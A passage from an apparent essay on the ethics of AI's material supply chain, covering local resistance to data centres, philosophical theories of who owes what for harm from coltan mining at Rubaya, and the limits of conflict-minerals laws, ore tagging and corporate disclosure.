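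In Miklian's study, developers had started building 16 per cent of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 per cent of other projects. But most of the first group were announced in 2026 and had had little time to start. After Miklian allowed for announcement date and project size, the difference shrank from 31 percentage points to 8, and the true effect could be zero. Developers cancelled 24 projects in the counties with early restrictions, 10 of them before the restriction was adopted. The restriction can't have caused those 10 cancellations, though protest before the vote might have.

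Surprisingly, the study also found that more projects had started where the records showed opposition before the restriction (17 of 71) than where they showed none (1 of 39). Miklian suggests that residents often organise after a developer has applied for permits, when a moratorium on new applications comes too late. A council that acts before anyone protests may act in time. However, the numbers are small, and the sources probably missed some protests.

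Protest does work in some cases. Fortune (2026) reported that an activist in Indiana counted more than a dozen projects that lost their rezoning petitions, and that Microsoft now lists local opposition as a business risk. Canelones and Cerrillos both got designs that use no cooling water. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of the cancelled projects would otherwise have gone ahead.

### Are the hosts powerless?

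These victories are strong evidence against the claim that host communities are generally powerless. A company usually gets its way by threatening to build somewhere else. Miklian points out that this threat works on officials who want the investment, but not on residents who want the company to leave. Many residents see little benefit in a building with 50 or 100 permanent jobs, so the threat has become much less effective in hundreds of American counties.

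However, their power to refuse depends on conditions that many hosts lack. A county must have the legal authority to refuse, hear about the project in time, and be able to do without the money. West Virginia's counties lack the authority, and Boyce did not hear in time. The people of Maconí and the diggers at Rubaya have nothing like an American zoning board. Most of the victories have also been refusals. A town that wants a data centre on better terms still has to bargain, and its power to say no helps only if the developer thinks the town might use it.

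The claim that host communities are powerless is therefore wrong about many American towns and much closer to the truth about mining districts. Critics who apply it to every place in AI's supply chain overlook what residents have achieved, but defenders can't cite those achievements as evidence that Maconí or the Anacé consented.

### Where do blocked projects go?

Some blocked projects may move to weaker communities, as in Colleton County, South Carolina, but nobody knows how often this happens. Miklian says longer follow-up is needed to see whether projects will eventually go ahead, be abandoned or move, because 86 of the 110 projects in counties with early restrictions were not announced until 2026.

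The indirect evidence is mixed. In Holtzman's data, the median income was $84,000 around cancelled or suspended projects and $89,000 around proposed ones, so cancellations were not concentrated in rich places. This suggests that less wealthy places can also refuse projects. Restrictions may also spread between counties. Miklian found that counties adopted them more often soon after another county with the same opposition group had done so, although this could be due to chance. If neighbouring counties copy one another, developers have to go farther to find a site where they face little resistance.

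About six in seven American counties still have no restrictions on data centres, so developers have many other places to build. The most exposed communities may be those that learn of a project late, whatever their income. A developer who has lost a public fight has good reason to prefer a county with one newspaper, officials willing to sign a confidentiality agreement and no rules on data centres. New York's pause stops a company from moving a large project to another county in the state, but the company can still move it to Pennsylvania.

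Researchers could test this by finding where each developer applied next after a cancellation, then comparing the two places' incomes, racial make-up, local news and planning staff. This would be difficult because developers often apply through shell companies, and officials who know which company is behind an application may have promised not to disclose it.

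## Who owes what to the people who bear the costs?

If a court finds that the gas turbines at Southaven broke the law, it will know which company to fine. Responsibility is harder to assign for the coltan mines at Rubaya. The chain from a miner there to a chatbot user runs through an armed group, a trader, a smelter, a component maker, a server maker, a cloud company and an AI developer. Each of them can truthfully say that others contributed too. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide who owes what in such cases, and their answers for this chain differ considerably.

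### The polluter or the beneficiary?

Under the polluter pays principle, whoever causes the damage pays for it. Governments cautiously endorsed this in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. They agreed that the polluter "should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution" as long as this does not distort international trade.

The principle works well for a power plant, but at Rubaya the people whose digging weakens the hillside earn a few dollars a day and die when it collapses. A sensible version would charge whoever controls the site, which is M23, the rebel group that taxes the ore. But nobody can make M23 pay, and applying the principle only at the mine leaves out every company that profits further along the supply chain.

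Writing about climate change, Caney contrasts the polluter pays principle with the ability to pay principle, under which the richest bear the cost whether or not they caused the problem. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* adds the beneficiary pays principle, under which those who gained from the harmful activity pay. Some philosophers think that principles for sharing the costs of climate change should apply to other problems too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*.

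Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, defends the beneficiary principle with an example. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy swaps the note, and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour is delighted, because he had meant to order the same peacock for £1,000 but forgot to post the letter. Butt thinks he should give the woman his £1,000. He did nothing wrong in receiving the peacock, but if he keeps the money as well, he takes advantage of a wrong done to her. Butt admits that audiences disagree sharply about this.

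Butt takes his title from the philosopher David Hume, who objected when a contractor repaired his house without his consent and then charged him. If unrequested benefits created debts, builders could repair any house they liked and send a bill. Butt accepts this, but the neighbour in his example owes the victim of a wrong, not someone who imposed a benefit in order to be paid.

Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, think that benefiting from a wrong does not by itself create a special duty to its victims. Suppose two people run into a café to escape a terrorist's bomb, meet there and later make a fortune together. They owe the victims of the attack nothing special. But someone who unknowingly receives a stolen car has to return it, because keeping it prolongs the owner's loss. If the thief sells the car and gives the cash away, the owner has a claim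 to the cash. A recipient who has innocently built plans around the car may owe less, but one who suspected the theft can't use that excuse.

Couto offers a different argument for the beneficiary principle. Many people accept that someone who accidentally damages a neighbour's property should pay for it, even if they were not at fault. Couto argues that anyone who accepts the best case for this view has strong reason to accept the parallel case for making innocent beneficiaries pay.

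How much an AI company owes depends on what counts as its benefit. At the August 2026 price, the 0.3 grams of tantalum in a standard server are worth about 28 cents. If safe mining doubled the price, a company would pay 28 cents more for a server that costs thousands of dollars, or about $4 million more for 15 million servers. But if the benefit is all the profit from servers that would not work without tantalum, the company owes far more. Butt's reasoning supports the smaller figure, because he asks beneficiaries to give up only what they gained from the wrong. Without M23, the companies would still have bought tantalum, probably at a somewhat higher price.

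### A shared duty to change the system

Iris Marion Young, one of the philosophers behind the idea of recognition justice, thought that looking for someone to blame was often the wrong place to start. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses clothing sweatshops as an example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used several small factories and people sewing at home. Owners of such factories often operate close to bankruptcy and can say with some justification that they can't afford to pay more.

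Young calls this structural injustice. Many people pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and together they keep others under a threat of domination or deprivation. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to this process shares a responsibility to change it. That responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and people can meet it only by acting with others. For Young, a thug who beats a worker is still guilty, but convicting him does not relieve brands and shoppers of their share of the responsibility.

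People do not bear equal responsibility. In the lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) suggested that people consider their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, the privileges it gives them and their interest in ending it. Companies with the power to change the injustice should use it. Privileged people without much power, such as well-off shoppers, can still adapt to change without serious hardship. Victims have the strongest interest in change and often know best what would work, so Young thinks they share the responsibility, though they may need outside help to organise safely.

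That last point sounds harsh when applied to a digger who would risk his life by organising under M23, but it guards against outsiders deciding what is good for him. In *Reconceiving Responsibility*, a review of Young's last book, Godoy (2013) argues that Young does not explain how rich consumers and distant workers could agree on what is unjust without shared democratic institutions. Godoy cites the child labour bans of the 1990s, which left many children with no income overnight and drove some into sex work or more dangerous jobs.

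Young's model also offers little to someone who has already suffered a loss. She saw no point in seeking compensation from everyone who contributed to a structural injustice, because nobody can trace what each one contributed. But a miner's widow needs money now, and a company can pay into a fund without knowing which of its capacitors contain metal from the pit where her husband died.

### Buying stolen goods

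Wenar (2008), in *Property Rights and the Resource Curse*, needs no new theory of responsibility, only the ordinary law of property. His argument goes like this:

1. A country's natural resources belong to its people, as the two main human rights treaties affirm.
2. Nobody can validly sell property without the owner's authorisation.
3. A people can't authorise a sale, even by staying silent, unless they can find out about it, can stop it without severe cost and are free from extreme manipulation by the seller.
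4. People living under the worst dictators and armed groups meet none of these conditions.
5. Companies that buy resources from such sellers are therefore handling stolen goods.

International practice lets whoever controls a territory by force sell its resources. Wenar considers this a leftover from before states recognised human rights. He mentions Congo's militias, who were already fighting over minerals for phone and laptop chips when he wrote.

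A buyer can sometimes keep goods that a seller obtained by deception or threats, but only if the buyer acted in good faith. Someone who buys a Rolex from a man carrying several inside his coat does not meet that condition. The warning signs about coltan from Rubaya are public. The Northern Miner's *Near 400 feared dead in DRC mine collapse* reports Congolese government figures showing that 112 to 125 tonnes of coltan cross from the Rubaya area into Rwanda each month and that Rwanda's official coltan exports rose by more than 200 per cent in 2025. The government is a party to the conflict, but a smelter offered Rwandan coltan after such a jump has good reason to ask where it came from.

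Wenar also proposes a remedy for goods made in other countries. If China bought $3 billion of oil from a regime with no right to sell it, the United States would put tariffs on Chinese imports until it had raised $3 billion, then hold the money in a "Clean Hands Trust" until the oil's owners had a government that could validly act for them. The sums could be large if this were applied to Rubaya. If coltan is about a quarter tantalum by weight, a year's output from the area contains roughly 340 to 375 tonnes of the metal, worth more than $300 million at the August 2026 price, though the unrefined ore would be worth less.

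The theory has awkward consequences elsewhere in AI's supply chain. Wenar used ratings from the watchdog Freedom House to identify countries where nobody could validly sell resources, and cited Congo as one where neither the government nor the rebels could claim to represent the whole people. If that were still true, Congo's cobalt quotas would be limits on the sale of stolen goods, and buyers would have to boycott all the country's minerals. In Chile, the theory's conditions are too easily met. Wenar holds that a country's resources belong to all its citizens, so a democratic government can sell the lithium under the Atacama even if the Lickan Antay, who live there, object.

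### Nine links in one chain

The table applies the four approaches to coltan that M23 taxes at Rubaya.

| | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Social connection | Stolen goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | Pays for damage from digging | Owes nothing | Shares the duty if organising is safe | Digs what belongs to all Congolese |
| Armed group | Pays the most | Returns its takings | Guilty of its crimes as well | The thief |
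| Trader | Pays if its orders drive the digging | Pays from its profit | Shares the duty | Handles stolen goods |
| Smelter | Pays for its own pollution | Pays from its profit | Large share, because it can refuse ore | Handles stolen goods if warned |
| Component maker | Pays for its own pollution | Pays a little | Moderate share | May hold stolen metal |
| Server maker | Pays for its own pollution | Pays a little | Large share if it can choose suppliers | May hold stolen metal |
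| Cloud company | Pays for its data centres, not the mine | Very little, or a great deal | Large share, from power and privilege | May hold stolen metal |
| AI developer | Pays nothing for the mine | Very little, or a great deal | Large share if it buys much computing | Buys a service that may depend on theft |
| User | Pays nothing for the mine | Almost nothing | Small share, met with others | Buys a service that may depend on theft |

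They all condemn M23 and disagree most about the cloud company. A strict polluter-pays rule would charge the company only for damage from its own buildings. Tubaro argues that the leading AI producers should bear responsibility for the damage because they set off the demand, even though value chains move the damage elsewhere. This extends "polluter" to include whoever places the order, which is reasonable for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on servers and could tell suppliers which smelters to use, but less so for a small firm that rents a few servers by the hour.

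Any principle that makes miners pay for the damage is wrong, and "polluter pays", taken literally, does this. Wenar's version makes them part of a theft, although they are also among the ore's owners and may have no other work.

Different principles can apply to different parties. Liability is the right principle for M23 and for a trader who knowingly buys from it. A smelter can use the stolen-goods argument to decide when to refuse ore, and Young's model fits the large companies that never deal with the mine but could change how the market works. None of the four explains very well who should support the families of the dead. Ability to pay may be the most practical way to decide that, because the richest companies in the chain could easily afford to finance a fund.

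### What does one user owe?

A single query adds almost nothing to anyone's suffering. The M23 rebels make an estimated $800,000 a month from Rubaya's coltan, or about $7 a kilogram. Producing the tantalum in a standard server takes about 1.2 grams of ore, so M23 would collect less than one cent per server even if all the ore came from Rubaya. If the server answers 100 million questions before it wears out, that is less than a hundred-millionth of a cent per question. An AI server may contain many times more tantalum, but the amount per question would still be tiny.

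Each user has a real but trivial duty, although some people conclude that users owe nothing because their choices make no difference. Suppose a company buys one more server whenever demand grows by 100 million questions. One question in every 100 million then triggers a purchase, and the rest change nothing. Nobody knows which question it will be, so the expected effect of each is a hundred-millionth of a server. A user could meet a lifetime's worth of this duty by giving a few cents to a Congolese clinic.

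Another argument, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, even if the result would have been the same without any one of them. The driver in a bank robbery can't excuse himself by saying that another driver was available. But chatbot users, unlike bank robbers, have no shared plan with M23 or with one another. Kutz's argument applies better to a purchasing manager who knows that a supplier's papers are false and signs the order anyway.

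Young's argument from political action is more convincing. She agrees that "a single shopper would not change the working conditions" in a sweatshop, but concludes that shoppers are still responsible and should act together. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops this into a duty to take part in global civil society, the network of campaigns and associations that pressure governments and companies.

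One person's signature on a petition usually has as little effect as one person's chatbot query, but people can combine their political efforts more easily than they can combine millions of separate decisions to ask a chatbot fewer questions. Young gives the example of Milwaukee, whose council voted in 2003 to buy city workers' clothing only from manufacturers that met labour standards. A university that buys AI access for 50,000 people could similarly refuse to sign a contract until the supplier names its smelters.

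Young concedes that nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to. An ordinary user therefore doesn't have to campaign about coltan in particular or give up chatbots. Someone who negotiates contracts for a large employer or works in procurement at a cloud company has far more influence and owes correspondingly more.

### The American law and its victims

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, was meant to stop companies from financing armed groups in Congo. Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must find out whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in products they make, or pay others to make, came from Congo or its nine neighbours. If the minerals may have come from there, the companies must investigate and publish a report. They may still buy the minerals, so the law relies mainly on the fear of bad publicity.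 In 2017 SEC staff weakened it by saying they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the investigation.

Many buyers left the region because that was easier than investigating their suppliers. The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found that armed groups then looted civilians more and that fighting shifted towards areas that mined gold, which was easier to smuggle. They argue that a group taxing a mine has some interest in keeping the local economy going, and loses that interest when the trade stops. In a separate study, Parker and two other colleagues estimated that infant deaths in villages near the affected mines rose by at least 143 per cent, probably because families could no longer afford health care.

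That estimate is large enough to warrant caution, and the law was not the only shock. Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in the east for six months from September 2010. Supporters of the law point to surveys by the Belgian research group IPIS in the mid-2010s, which found armed men at a much smaller share of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines than of gold mines. That may mean the law worked, or armed groups may simply have moved to gold. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

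Given this record, Wenar's proposal could also harm miners, because it too works by cutting off sales. A court may be right that a rebel group has no title to the ore, but enforcing that judgment can take away a miner's only income. A boycott does less damage if the miners have a say in its design and buyers pay for a lawful alternative nearby.

### Two European laws

Since 2021, the European Union's conflict minerals regulation has required companies that import more than a set amount of tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold, or their ores, to check their suppliers. The rule covers conflict zones anywhere in the world. It doesn't cover metals inside finished goods, so a European firm that imports 10,000 servers containing tantalum doesn't have to investigate where the tantalum came from.

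The due diligence directive of 2024 would partly fill this gap, because it requires very large companies to look for serious human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers, including at mines. Amendments adopted in early 2026 narrowed it considerably. It now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion of turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. They don't have to comply until July 2029. The largest cloud companies should be covered, but many component makers will not be.

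The amendments also removed a common European rule on when victims could sue. A family from Rubaya would have to find a national law that allowed the claim, then prove a connection that is very hard to trace through the supply chain. Regulators can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the money need not go to anyone in Congo. The directive's duties have not started, so nobody can yet say whether it reduces harm.

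### Why tags fail at Rubaya

Companies rely heavily on tagging to comply with these laws. At an approved mine, an agent seals each bag of ore and attaches a numbered tag. An exporter records the number, and a smelter accepts the bag because its papers match. But the tag identifies the bag, not the ore inside it, so someone can fill a bag with smuggled ore at an approved mine, or take the ore to Rwanda and tag it there as Rwandan.

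According to The Northern Miner, the Congolese government says these schemes have neither curbed illicit production nor made sites like Rubaya safer. Global Witness had already accused ITSCI, the region's main tagging scheme, of letting in smuggled ore, which ITSCI denied. M23 replied to the government that deadly mining accidents also happen in areas under state control and that poverty forces people into the pits.

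Both sides have obvious interests, but M23's reply identifies a weakness in the laws. Section 1502 and the EU minerals regulation mainly address the financing of conflict, not safety. Even a perfect tag, proving that no armed group had taxed a bag of ore, would not rule out that the ore came from an unsupported tunnel where people die after heavy rain. Neither law covers copper, cobalt, gallium or rare earths, so most of the metals in AI hardware fall outside them.

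### What the companies disclose

Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, all file conflict minerals reports with the SEC. These reports typically list the smelters and refiners that suppliers have named, the metal each processes, and often its country and audit status. The 259 companies in Nvidia's supply chain for the four metals are smelters and refiners, not mines.

It makes sense to check smelters, because a few dozen of them process most of the world's tantalum. But smelter lists come mainly from questionnaires, and suppliers often name all the smelters they use, not just the ones they use for the customer asking. Readers usually can't tell which smelter supplied the metal in a particular AI chip, how much it supplied or which mines it bought from. A smelter can also pass an audit and still receive ore with false papers.

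The reporting rule doesn't cover some of the companies that matter most here. An AI developer that only rents computing power doesn't make servers or hire anyone to make them, so it has nothing to report, however much hardware its models need. A developer that doesn't report to the SEC doesn't have to file either.

Schön and colleagues recommend replacing companies' self-reporting on AI's environmental effects with independent verification, which would help here too. For tantalum, an independent auditor could compare the tonnage each smelter buys from Rwanda with what Rwandan mines can plausibly produce. A large gap would be good evidence of smuggling even if every bag had a valid tag. Cloud companies have the purchasing power to make that audit a condition of buying servers.
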